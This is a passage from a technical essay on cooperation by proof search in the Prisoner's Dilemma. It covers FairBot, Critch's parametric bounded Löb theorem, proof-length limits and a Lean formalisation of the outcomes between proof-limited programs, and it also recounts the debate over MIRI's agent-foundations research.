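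Ngo later refined the argument by noting that a concept can make sense in ordinary cases and stop making sense in the limit. Some organisms are fitter than others, but it is hard to say what a perfectly fit organism would be, or whether it would live for ever and have infinitely many offspring. If perfect rationality is a similar extrapolation, adding limits to it afterwards will not help much. Ngo suggested that if AIXI isn't worth studying, its time-limited version probably isn't either, though he admitted that he knew almost nothing about that version. Similarly, a theorem about FairBot(k) may be correct and still describe nothing that anyone builds, if the agents people build do not decide by searching for formal proofs.

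Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, thought this misdescribed his position. He too expected rationality to be more like fitness than momentum, but he argued that fitness is part of the theory of evolution, which biologists value. He also denied that agent foundations is mostly the study of the limit of perfect rationality. In his view, researchers in the field inherited that ideal from Bayesian decision theory and are trying to fit it into the physical world. One example is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them.

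Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought the important question was whether a theory is precise enough to build on. A programmer who writes "x + y" can ignore the circuits underneath because the sum is almost always right. Engineers can build many layers on such an abstraction. A looser theory supports conclusions about things directly related to it, but the errors soon become too large to build further. Shah thought, without much confidence, that any theory MIRI produced would be of the looser kind and that advanced AI systems would be at least two layers away from it. Daniel Filan replied that engineers can design a layer to tolerate faults in the layer below, which is why a computer keeps working when a few of its transistors fail.

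Cooperation by proof in its current form does badly on Shah's test, because FairBot cannot use a proof that even slightly exceeds its search limit. Filan's reply shows that doing better would require a version of the result in which agents still cooperate when their reasoning about each other is slightly wrong.

Kosoy sided with MIRI on the need for mathematics. She cited cryptography, which might have looked in the 1960s like a messy craft that theory could not help. Cryptographers can now trace the security of many different protocols to a few well-studied conjectures. She also argued that some computational limits are simple and general enough to belong in a basic theory of agents, such as the requirement that running time grow no faster than a polynomial. Ngo answered that mathematical models of evolution don't help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy preferred to compare AI to a car, which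 nobody would want to design without mechanics and thermodynamics. These analogies show that mathematical theory helps designers in some fields and not in others, but they don't establish whether it will help in the study of agents.

Ngo has since reversed his position and says he now endorses something very close to what he had called realism. More recently, he argues in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that agency follows "scale-free" principles. On this view, technical work on AI alignment can benefit from what people learn about economies, societies and political systems. This puts him on the side of people who want a general theory of agents, but it gives little support to proof search in particular, since societies do not make decisions by searching for proofs in Peano Arithmetic.

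### The 2016 assessment and what came after it

The same doubts affected the field's funding. Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's best papers and results from 2015 and 2016, all on agent foundations, and gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016) reports that its technical advisers saw limited potential in this agenda for reducing risks from advanced AI, compared with other research, and agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.75 million over three years, while noting that in 2016 it had been unconvinced by the approach and had found the technical quality of the research hard to judge.

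MIRI's reply did not depend on deep learning failing. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* attributes the disagreement partly to MIRI's relative pessimism about aligning advanced AI without new paradigms "more theoretically principled than present-day machine learning techniques". One could accept much of the advisers' forecast and still think the work worth doing, because the alternatives looked worse. Demski later told Shah something similar. He doubted that the theory would be ready in time to affect real systems, but was so pessimistic about managing without it that he worked on the assumption that it would be.

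This part of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI will be without better theory, which no theorem about FairBot could settle. Deep learning has dominated AI in the ten years since the assessment, so the advisers' condition looks more likely to hold than it did in 2016. But the advisers were judging whether the research would be useful, not whether trained networks behave like the idealised agents in any respect. Answering that second question requires examining the networks.

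A reviewer of Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls it underrated. The reviewer says that many people now talk about having AI systems do alignment research, but few think hard about what those systems should work on, and suggests Kosoy's open problems. The UK AI Security Institute also lists learning theory as a research area in its Alignment Project, but its *Learning Theory* is about how training shapes the way a model generalises to new situations. This is closer to Ngo's original recommendation to study how intelligent systems work before theorising about their limiting case.

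### What each view predicts

The disagreement about agents like FairBot comes down to four questions. No one has published predictions on all four, so some of the predictions here are inferences from more general arguments.

| Question | Study unlimited agents first | Start from limits and learning | Doubt that formal proof describes real agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a limit on proof length merely add a threshold? | Mostly yes. With a large enough budget, FairBot(k) acts like FairBot. | Not by default. Each result needs a new proof, and the budget must be affordable. | It hardly matters, because realistic agents don't search for proofs. |
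| Does randomness destroy the results or repair them? | It spoils exact proofs, but a little noise should leave the conclusions roughly intact. | It can repair them, because an agent that tries an action learns what it does. Traps are the exception. | It destroys them, because they depend on certainty. |
| Does probabilistic reasoning meet the same obstacles? | Opinion is divided. Critch expects effects like Löb's theorem well outside logic, while Soares expects self-trust to become easier. | It meets different ones, such as traps and environments that contain the agent's equals. | Probably not. The obstacles come from using logic. |
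| Do running systems show any of this? | Yes, and more so as they become better reasoners. | Yes, where they have had enough experience to learn from. | They may cooperate, but because of their training or their resemblance to each other. |

A theorem about proof length could satisfy people who study unlimited agents and still disappoint Kosoy. For example, it might show that FairBot(k) cooperates with itself when k exceeds some threshold, but the threshold might be so high that no computer could carry out the search.

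Randomness could easily have opposite effects on different results. If a program defects on one run in a thousand, FairBot cannot prove that the program cooperates, so it defects against a program that almost always cooperates. But for an agent that compares its own actions, a small chance of taking each action removes the certainty that spurious proofs rely on, namely that some action won't be taken.

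Running systems are the hardest case to interpret. A language model that cooperates with a copy of itself may have read about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so its cooperation is weak evidence that the theorems apply to it. A better test would use a case where the theorems give a surprising answer. For example, two FairBots cooperate, but two programs that cooperate unless they find a proof that the other defects will both defect. If AI systems that had never seen these results followed the same pattern when given the two policies, their behaviour would be hard to explain by imitation or mutual resemblance.

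## Does cooperation by proof survive a limit on proof length?

Cooperation by proof survives a limit on proof length if the limit is high enough. Critch proved in 2016 that once the limit k exceeds some threshold, FairBot(k) finds a proof that its copy cooperates, so both copies cooperate. MIRI presented the result as an answer to readers who had objected to the oracles in the earlier papers and worried that some of the theorems would fail for finite computations. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019) is a peer-reviewed account of this theorem and a second one about cooperation between different programs. The first theorem does not give the size of the threshold, so it leaves open whether any computer could run a FairBot that cooperates this way.

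### Why a single limit is not enough

FairBot(k) searches only proofs of at most k symbols, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it directly. The obvious fix is to add the limit k to every box in the classical proof. The self-referential sentence Ψ is then equivalent to □ₖΨ → P, or "if this sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, then P".

This fails at the step from a proof of Ψ to a proof of P. Suppose we have a proof of Ψ that is k symbols long. We can derive □ₖΨ → P from it, but to reach P we must also prove □ₖΨ by writing out a check of the first proof inside PA. The finished proof of P contains both the original k symbols and this check, so it is longer than k symbols. FairBot(k) therefore never checks it, and the guarantee in the code does not apply.

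Critch uses two limits, a short one for proofs of Ψ and the full budget k for proofs of P. This leaves room to check a proof of Ψ within k. But Critch must then show that Ψ has a proof within the short limit, and for a single fixed budget there is no obvious reason why it should.

He therefore treats the budget k as a variable and proves a single statement about all budgets. The length of that proof does not depend on k. Applying the statement to a particular budget adds a few lines containing the number k, which takes few symbols to write. Even a trillion has only thirteen digits. The proofs that the argument needs therefore grow only about as fast as the number of digits in k, so they fit well within the budget once k is large enough.

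Logicians had already studied proofs of limited length. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch mentions Pavel Pudlák's work on sentences stating that a system has no short proof of a contradiction. Critch says he could probably have given a fairly quick proof by citing Pudlák, except that the agents' code often refers to the proof lengths in question. Raising FairBot's limit, k, also changes the sentence that needs a proof, because that sentence is about a program with k written into it.

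### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

The limit has to count symbols rather than lines. A line can be any length, so there are infinitely many proofs of at most k lines, and a search through them might never end.

Let P(k) be a formula with one free variable k, so that P(1), P(2) and so on are separate sentences. For FairBot, P(k) will be "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)". Let f be a computable function that grows fast enough, in a sense that the proof makes clear. Suppose that

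⊢ for all k: □ₙP(k) → P(k), where n = f(k).

Then there is a number K such that

⊢ for all k > K: P(k).

The function f gives the proof limit for each k, and K is the threshold. The theorem is called parametric because k is a parameter throughout the argument. In both displayed lines, ⊢ comes before "for all k", which means that PA proves one general statement, not just each case separately.

The proof needs three facts about the lengths of proofs, which replace the three facts about the unlimited provability box. O(log k) stands for any length that is at most a constant plus a constant multiple of log k.

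- **Special cases.** If PA proves "for all k, F(k)", then for each particular k the sentence F(k) has a proof of O(log k) symbols. PA can prove that it does.
- **Combination.** A proof of A → B and a proof of A together give a proof of B. Its length is the sum of the two lengths plus a little more for writing out B, which takes O(log k) symbols for the sentences in this argument.
- **Verification.** If A has a proof of at most n symbols, then the sentence □ₙA has a proof of at most e(n) symbols, where e is some fixed function. PA can prove this as well.

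The first fact depends on how the system writes numbers. If it wrote 5 as 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, the number k would take about 2k symbols, and no sentence mentioning k would fit within the budget. Critch therefore assumes a system with something like ordinary decimal or binary notation. He also expects e to be linear, so that the length of the proof needed to verify another proof is at most a fixed multiple of the original's length. This is plausible, since the original can be verified line by line.

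Finally, the argument uses a version of the diagonal lemma with a parameter k. It supplies a single self-referential formula Ψ(k), along with one proof that covers every k. The ordinary lemma supplies only one sentence at a time, so applying it separately for every k would give infinitely many unrelated sentences, with no control over how the proofs about them grow.

The proof below uses f(k) = k, the case that applies to FairBot(k). It also uses a shorter limit s, which depends on k. As k grows, s must eventually exceed every constant multiple of log k, but s + e(s) must be much smaller than k. If verification is linear, s = (log₂ k)² meets both conditions.

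1. By the parametric diagonal lemma there is a formula Ψ(k) such that ⊢ for all k: Ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛΨ(k) → P(k)). Read Ψ(k) as "if this sentence has a proof of at most s symbols, then P(k)".
2. The left-to-right half of step 1 has a proof of fixed length. For each k, its special case therefore has a proof of O(log k) symbols.
3. Suppose that Ψ(k) has a proof of at most s symbols. Combining it with step 2 gives a proof of □ₛΨ(k) → P(k), with s + O(log k) symbols.
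4. On the same supposition, the verification fact gives a proof of □ₛΨ(k), with at most e(s) symbols.
5. Steps 3 and 4 combine into a proof of P(k) with s + e(s) + O(log k) symbols.
6. For every k above some number K₁, that total is less than k. Hence ⊢ for all k > K₁: □ₛΨ(k) → □ₖP(k).
7. The assumption of the theorem turns □ₖP(k) into P(k), so ⊢ for all k > K₁: □ₛΨ(k) → P(k).
8. This is the right-hand side of step 1. Hence ⊢ for all k > K₁: Ψ(k).
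9. The proof of step 8 is one text of fixed length, so for each k > K₁ the sentence Ψ(k) has a proof of O(log k) symbols. Above some possibly larger number K, that is less than s. Hence ⊢ for all k > K: □ₛΨ(k).
10. Steps 7 and 9 give ⊢ for all k > K: P(k).

The steps follow the same order as in the classical proof, but steps 6 and 9 add requirements on proof length. At step 6, a proof of Ψ(k) together with its verification must fit within the budget. At step 9, the proof of Ψ(k) that the argument has just produced must fit within the short limit. A particular k might fail either requirement, but every large enough k meets both.

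The same calculation shows that a general limit f(k) must allow s + e(s) + O(log k) symbols. If verification is linear, any f that eventually exceeds every multiple of log k grows fast enough. FairBot(k)'s limit of k is far larger than the theorem requires.

### FairBot(k) against itself

Let P(k) be the sentence "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)". If this sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates, which makes the sentence true. PA can prove this from the code, and one proof covers every k because the programs differ only in the number written into them. So PA proves that □ₖP(k) → P(k) for all k, which is the assumption of the theorem. PA therefore proves P(k) for every k above some K.

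FairBot(k) will find a proof of P(k) only if the proof fits within its budget. The general statement has a proof of some fixed length N, so for a particular k, P(k) has a proof of N + O(log k) symbols. Suppose, for illustration, that N is one million and each special case adds 100 × log₂ k symbols. The proof for k = 1,002,000 has about 1,001,993 symbols, just within the budget of 1,002,000. The margin widens quickly with larger budgets, since doubling k adds only 100 symbols to the proof.

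The proof covers all large limits on proof length at once and ends with one special case, so the infinite regress that people expect does not arise here either.

Critch and colleagues (2022) restated the result for a program they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which is the same as FairBot(k). They considered institutions as well as software, assuming that each institution can see the other's true operating procedures.

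In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) distinguish outcomes that hold at every proof budget from those that hold only at large ones. At every budget, FairBot(k) is unexploitable and defects against a program that always defects, because no false sentence has a proof of any length.

Even cooperation with a program that always cooperates requires a minimum budget, because the proof has to fit within it. That proof involves no self-reference and is presumably short, but Duclaux and colleagues show that it exists using Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any sentence true in every model of a theory is provable in that theory. This argument does not give the proof's length, so they do not compute a threshold even for this easy case.

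The theorem also settles Critch's doubt about IndignationBot, the program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because the theorem's assumption holds for that sentence too. When the limit on proof length is large enough, IndignationBot defects against a program that always cooperates, just as it does with no limit. So the limit does not remove this spurious proof, and Critch concluded that "infinite computational resources are not to blame for the weirdness".

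### Different programs with different budgets

Two FairBots with the same code and budget are a special case, in which Tennenholtz's copy-checking program would also cooperate. The more interesting claim, that programs with different code and budgets can cooperate, requires a small change to the design.

Suppose FairBot(m) can search only for proofs of up to one million symbols, and it meets a FairBot(n) whose limit n has two million binary digits. The number n is part of the opponent's source code, so the sentence "FairBot(n) cooperates with FairBot(m)" is more than a million symbols long unless n has a shorter description. A proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so FairBot(m) cannot find one, however simple the reasoning, and it defects.

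Critch solves this by letting the limit on proof length grow with the length of the opponent's code. Let G be an increasing function, and let ℓ be the length of the opponent's source code. A program A(k) is G-fair if PA proves that, for every k and every opponent, A(k) cooperates with the opponent whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that the opponent cooperates with A(k). Adding G(ℓ) to FairBot's search limit makes it G-fair. Programs very different from FairBot can also be G-fair, because the definition concerns only what a program does when such a proof exists.

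The second theorem is that if A and B are both G-fair, and G grows fast enough, then there is a threshold r such that A(m) and B(n) cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both greater than r. The budgets m and n can be arbitrarily far apart.

As in the unlimited case, we apply Löb's argument to the joint sentence "A(m) cooperates with B(n), and B(n) cooperates with A(m)". The remaining step is to check that the proofs fit within both budgets.

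The sentences involved mention both m and n, so their length depends mainly on the larger of the two. A(m) has a search limit of m + G(ℓ). If m is larger, the first term is enough by itself, since the proofs grow only with the number of digits in m. If n is larger, the first term may be too small, but the code of B(n) contains the digits of n, so ℓ grows with them and G(ℓ) raises the limit enough. The same reasoning applies to B(n). In both cases, G must grow faster than the work needed to verify proofs whose length is a multiple of ℓ.

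So programs that different people write separately can still cooperate under a proof limit if both are G-fair, PA can prove that each is G-fair, and both budgets are large enough. A program that usually cooperates when it has reason to expect cooperation does not qualify.

### Could the threshold be a non-standard number?

Soon after Critch's paper appeared, Patrick Stevens objected in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (2016) that the threshold might not be a number in the ordinary sense. He grants that the theorem may be true and its proof correct, but questions its application to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

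The objection begins with the fact that some models of PA (collections of objects that satisfy its axioms) contain non-standard numbers. A reasoner who relies on the axioms alone cannot tell which model it is in. Stevens asks what the theorem would mean in a non-standard model, where "there is a number K" would mean that the model contains a suitable K, which might be non-standard.

He illustrates the danger with a chain of sentences a₀, a₁, a₂, …, where a₀ is an axiom and each sentence implies the next. To prove a₂, one starts from a₀, derives a₁ and then derives a₂. In a non-standard model, for a non-standard number K, there is an object that counts in the model as a proof of the K-th sentence by the same method. From outside the model, this "proof" is infinitely long. If FairBot's threshold were such a number, only FairBots with infinite budgets would be sure to cooperate. We can run a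 program only for an ordinary finite number of steps, so we would never see the cooperation.

This objection fails against the theorem as Critch finally stated it, in a version dated a month after Stevens's note. There the words "there is a number K" stand outside the sign ⊢, so they are a claim in ordinary mathematics about ordinary numbers, and PA does not have to prove that K exists. Stevens's transcription also puts K outside, but he then reads the whole line, including ⊢, as a statement inside a model. The sign ⊢ means that an actual finite proof exists, and a non-standard model does not affect whether one exists.

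K is a point beyond which s + e(s) + O(log k) stays below k and the length of the proof of Ψ(k) stays below s. The constants hidden in O(log k) count symbols in finite texts, so they are ordinary numbers. K is therefore an ordinary number too, because it is set by where explicit functions with ordinary constants cross.

FairBot(k) goes through texts of up to k symbols and checks whether each is a proof. For an ordinary k there are finitely many such texts, and all models of PA agree on which of them are proofs, so the result of the search does not depend on the choice of model.

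The worry would be stronger if the theorem said only that PA proves "there is a K such that P(k) holds for all k > K". A non-standard model could then satisfy the statement with a non-standard K. But if everything PA proves is true of the ordinary numbers, an ordinary K must also exist. This need not follow in a system with false axioms. For example, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction, although no ordinary number does.

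In their version, Duclaux and colleagues state explicitly that the threshold is an ordinary natural number. They also include the length limit in the conclusion, so for every k above the threshold, P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, which is exactly what FairBot(k) needs. But the threshold could still be too large for any computer anyone will ever build, and Critch's theorem does not exclude this.

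### What it costs to verify a proof

Verification is the step most likely to raise the threshold. Critch assumed that PA can verify a proof of n symbols with another proof whose length, e(n), is a fixed multiple of n. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved an upper bound on e(n) for their own proof system, which is PA with two added symbols for the actions C and D. Their bound is a polynomial in n of degree 16.

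They worked in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small program called the kernel can check. They first proved the bounded Löb theorem and FairBot's cooperation with itself, assuming that verification takes a suitable amount of work. This took about 23,000 lines of Lean, including the definitions of the system. Removing that assumption took another 96,000 lines, more than half of the project's total of about 159,000.

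This is difficult partly because step 4 of the proof takes place inside PA, so PA must itself be able to prove that verification takes little work, and must do so for all budgets at once. PA's language describes only numbers, so a whole proof has to be represented as one enormous number, and even a simple statement such as "this line follows from those two" becomes an arithmetic claim that must be derived.

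Language models wrote most of the Lean code, using definitions and statements that the human researchers designed. Lean's kernel checks every theorem, whoever wrote the proof, but it cannot check that a definition captures the intended idea. Readers who want to trust the results still have to examine ten basic definitions, such as the definition of proof length, and trust the existing formal-logic library that the project builds on.

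The polynomial bound is weaker than the linear one Critch assumed, but it is strong enough for the theorem because the argument only requires verifying proofs whose length grows like a power of log k. The 16th power of such a length is still a power of log k, which is less than k when k is large enough. So Critch's conclusion holds without the linear bound, at least when both programs have the same budget.

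"Eventually" can mean only at very large k, though. Duclaux and colleagues do not calculate a threshold, but a rough calculation that ignores constants gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that the proofs to verify have about log₂ k symbols, so that the bound for verifying them is (log₂ k)¹⁶. When k is one million, log₂ k is about 20, and its 16th power is about 6 × 10²⁰, or around 600 trillion times the budget k. Apart from trivially small values of k, the 16th power drops below k only near k = 2¹⁰⁸, which is about 3 × 10³². With a linear bound, again ignoring constants, verification needs only log₂ k, which is always smaller than k.

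This calculation illustrates a proved upper bound and does not estimate the real threshold. Verification may require much less than the bound allows, and a better proof might lower the exponent. FairBot(k) might also find a shorter proof of cooperation than the one the theorem constructs. However, the ignored constants could be large, and the result is sensitive to choices within the argument. For example, if the proofs to verify have (log₂ k)² symbols, as in the choice of s suggested earlier, the crossing point moves from 2¹⁰⁸ to 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

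The degree of the bound matters even more for programs with different budgets. Critch described the extra allowance G(ℓ) as a small term that adjusts for the size of the opponent. That is reasonable if verification is linear, because G then only has to grow slightly faster than the length of the opponent's code. If the best known bound has degree 16, this argument guarantees cooperation only if G grows faster than the 16th power of that length, which is 10⁴⁸ for an opponent with 1,000 symbols of code. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem in their tables of outcomes by giving both programs the same budget.

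### A finite search can still be impossible to carry out

Unlike the unlimited FairBot, FairBot(k) always finishes its search, but the number of texts it may have to examine grows exponentially with k. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2ᵏ texts of length k. Even k = 300, which is too short for an interesting proof in PA about two programs, gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ texts, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

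The search can be shorter if FairBot(k) tries the shortest texts first and stops when it finds a proof of cooperation. Against its copy, it needs to search only up to N + O(log k) symbols, where N is the length of the general proof. For a fixed N, the number of texts up to that length grows only polynomially in k. But this number also grows exponentially with N, so the search would be infeasible even if N were only a few hundred symbols. Against a program that always defects, there is no proof to find, so FairBot(k) tries every text up to its full budget before it defects.

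A cleverer search could help in some cases, because the theorem requires only that FairBot(k) cooperate whenever a proof of at most k symbols exists, regardless of the search order. For example, each programmer could supply a proof of cooperation along with the program. FairBot(k) could check the supplied proof first, which is far quicker than searching for one, and search exhaustively only if the check failed. Two such programs could cooperate without searching. Somebody would first have to write out the whole proof in the programs' own formal system, which the Lean development does not do because it is a proof about that system.

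Practical theorem provers follow heuristics instead of searching exhaustively, so they miss many proofs. For a program that uses one, "if there is a proof of at most k symbols, then I cooperate" may be false. The bounded Löb theorem would then not apply, and one would need a new theorem about the proofs the program finds.

For FairBot's cooperation with itself, a limit on proof length therefore adds a threshold and changes little else, as people who favoured studying unlimited agents first had argued. Kosoy's demand for a practical budget remains unmet. Duclaux and colleagues call FairBot's search "computationally impractical" and derive the outcomes by proving what the programs would do, without running them.

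## Which results change or stay undecided under a proof limit?

In 2014, Barasz and colleagues wrote that one could build limited versions of all their agents, and that "with the right parameters all of our theorems will hold for such agents". A 2021 note on the paper warned that bounded versions of its results still lacked proofs. By then Critch had proved that FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy. But the 2014 paper covers a large class of programs, and some of them must reason about a search that finds nothing, which FairBot doesn't have to do against its copy.

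Critch and colleagues published ten open problems in 2022, and several of them involve this difficulty. Three are about what happens when one particular limited program meets another. One is whether a limited version of PrudentBot exists. Another concerns a game with a third, more aggressive action. The program they want would cooperate if it could prove mutual cooperation, defect if it could prove only mutual defection, and otherwise attack. Its search for a proof of mutual defection must account for the failure of its search for a proof of mutual cooperation, and they did not see how to apply the bounded Löb theorem there.

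The most general problem is to find a bounded version, which tracks proof lengths, of the logic that Barasz and colleagues used to calculate outcomes. With such a logic, the existing program for calculating outcomes could also calculate how large a budget each agent needs. Later work has settled some of the pairings but has not produced the general logic.

### What PrudentBot has to prove

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot because they consider it a fault that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates. They give the example of someone with a cold who could stay at home or go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that always cooperates, yet few people would infect their friends in return for the virus not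 mutating.

PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the condition about DefectBot because it cooperates even with DefectBot. With no limit on proof length, PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and is unexploitable.

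Within the class of agents that Barasz and colleagues study, an agent that provably cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot must check how its opponent treats some third program. They prove that if an agent considers only how its opponent treats it, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Such an agent cannot tell the two apart once FairBot's cooperation is provable.

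The stronger system is necessary because FairBot defects against DefectBot only because there is no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, since that would again amount to proving its own consistency. PA does prove from DefectBot's code that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can rule out such a proof and conclude that FairBot defects.

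PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but it can verify a proof of this in PA+1, so it can prove that PrudentBot's condition about DefectBot holds. PrudentBot's action then depends only on whether PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it, and the two programs cooperate by the same argument as two FairBots.

### Success is easier to prove than failure

The limited PrudentBot that Critch and colleagues asked for searches a single system for both proofs, within k symbols. The proof that the opponent cooperates is the kind the bounded Löb theorem supplies, and its length grows only with the number of digits in k. When the opponent is FairBot(k), the proof that it defects against DefectBot must instead show that a search limited to k symbols fails.

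Proving that a search succeeds only requires showing that one suitable proof exists, whereas proving that it fails requires ruling out every text of up to k symbols. For any particular k, PA can do this by checking the texts one at a time, but the resulting proof would be far longer than k symbols. The result therefore depends on whether there is a shorter proof that fits within k symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues show that no shortcut always works. Their example is a program called AntiBot, playing against a copy of itself. AntiBot searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, of the sentence "AntiBot defects against AntiBot". It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

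1. Suppose that the sentence has a proof of at most k symbols. AntiBot finds it and cooperates, so the sentence is false. But the system proves only true sentences, so there is no such proof.
2. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects, which makes the sentence true.
3. Suppose that, whenever a search of budget k fails, a proof of at most k symbols could establish what the program does as a result. Then the sentence in step 2 would have such a proof, which contradicts step 1.

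The sentence about AntiBot is equivalent to "this sentence has no proof of at most k symbols", a limited version of the sentence Gödel used in his first incompleteness theorem. It is true, and PA can prove it, but only with a proof longer than k symbols.

This doesn't show that proving failure always takes such a long proof. AntiBot searches for a proof about itself, and other failed searches might have shorter proofs of failure. For some very simple programs, nobody knows whether such shorter proofs exist. One example involves CupodBot(k), the limited form of the program mentioned earlier that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues define another program, CupodTrollBot(k), which searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly that of CupodBot(k). It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates.

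CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k) at every budget k, because FairBot(k) is not CupodBot(k) and so CupodTrollBot(k) finds no proof. A reader can work this out from the code, but FairBot(k) cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates. That requires proving that CupodTrollBot(k)'s search, also limited to k symbols, fails. If that proof fits within the limit, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, FairBot(k) defects and gets 3 because CupodTrollBot(k) still cooperates.

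This is hard because the two programs have equal budgets. If FairBot's budget were far larger than CupodTrollBot(k)'s, it would allow a proof that goes through all the texts of up to k symbols, and both programs would cooperate.

### How long is a proof of consistency?

The undecided cases depend on how long a proof PA needs to show that it has no contradiction below a given length. Con(n) is the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". FairBot(k) looks for a proof that CupodTrollBot(k)'s search fails. If PA had a contradiction with slightly fewer than k symbols, a few more symbols would turn it into a proof of the false sentence that CupodTrollBot(k) is looking for, and the search would succeed. So a few more lines would turn a proof that the search fails into a proof that there is no contradiction of nearly k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that if FairBot(k)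 finds its proof, then for large k PA proves Con(k − O(log k)) in k + O((log k)²) symbols.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not exclude this, because it concerns the sentence that there is no contradiction of any length. For each particular n, PA proves Con(n), since only finitely many texts need checking. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, showed that a proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than zero. If ε were ½, for example, a proof of Con(10¹²) would need at least a million symbols. That is far below 10¹², so a lower bound of this kind does not exclude a proof of about n symbols. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, whether such a proof exists is an open question.

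If someone proved that every proof of Con(n) needs at least, say, 2n symbols, it would follow that FairBot(k) defects against CupodTrollBot(k) for large k. But finding a proof of Con(n) with about n symbols would not by itself show that FairBot(k) cooperates, because FairBot(k) cannot use a proof that is even one symbol over its limit.

### Outcomes for twelve programs and for PrudentBot

Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program's game against its own copy. All programs that search for proofs have the same limit of k symbols. For 69 pairs, they prove what happens at every sufficiently large k. For the other nine, they prove only what happens if a certain proof fits within k symbols and what happens if it doesn't.

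All nine conditional pairs involve FairBot(k) or CIMCIC(k) ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), a program by Critch and colleagues. CIMCIC(k) cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects. Critch and colleagues showed that it cooperates with itself and with FairBot(k) at large budgets. In the conditional pairs, FairBot(k) or CIMCIC(k) would have to prove a statement that is true only because some proof search fails.

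This can happen even if the opponent doesn't search for proofs. A program called DBot simulates its opponent against DefectBot and plays the opposite action. FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot(k). To prove that DBot cooperates, FairBot(k) has to prove that its own search would fail against DefectBot.

One of the 2022 open problems, the game between CupodBot(k) and CIMCIC(k), now depends on whether either of two proofs fits within k symbols. If CIMCIC(k) can prove its implication within that limit, both cooperate. If it can't, but CupodBot(k) can prove that CIMCIC(k) defects, both defect. If neither proof fits, CupodBot(k) cooperates and CIMCIC(k) defects. Critch and colleagues had already narrowed the game down to these three outcomes. The newer work adds that either proof would give a proof, about k symbols long, that no contradiction can be proved within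 nearly k symbols.

PrudentBot is not one of the twelve, but Duclaux and colleagues also worked out how a proof-limited version of it behaves. Their work shows that such a version exists, but not whether it keeps the property that made the original attractive.

| PrudentBot's opponent | No limit | Limit k, proof of failure too long | Limit k, proof of failure fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | PrudentBot defects, opponent cooperates | The same | The same |
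| DefectBot | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect |
| FairBot | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate |

If the proof that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot is too long for PrudentBot(k) to find, PrudentBot(k) defects against FairBot(k). FairBot(k) then can't prove that PrudentBot(k) cooperates, so it defects too. With the payoffs used earlier, two such PrudentBots would get 1 each, while two FairBots get 2 each. Checking how its opponent plays against DefectBot would therefore lower PrudentBot's payoff by 1 against each copy of itself, although it raises its payoff by 1 against CooperateBot.

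Duclaux and colleagues remark that with budgets there is no stronger system to use, only a larger budget. This is true of their set-up, where all programs use one system, but it doesn't seem to follow from having a budget. A limited PrudentBot could check its opponent's behaviour towards DefectBot in PA+1, as the original PrudentBot does. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it has a short proof that FairBot(k)'s search in PA fails against DefectBot. The bounded Löb theorem should then lead to cooperation at large budgets, by the same steps as in the unlimited case. Duclaux and colleagues do not prove a result for this version, and it would not help with CupodTrollBot(k), where FairBot(k) has to prove in PA that a search in PA fails.

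Duclaux and colleagues tested how much the open question affects a whole population by simulating one in which programs meet at random and those with above-average payoffs become more common. They used eight of the twelve programs, including FairBot(k) but not CIMCIC(k), so only two pairs were conditional. When they assumed that the proofs of failure don't fit, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they assumed that the proofs do fit, 959 did, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. So the open question made little difference for these eight programs. PrudentBot(k) was not among them, and the question might matter much more in a population with many PrudentBots.

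### FairBot(k) against CupodBot(k)

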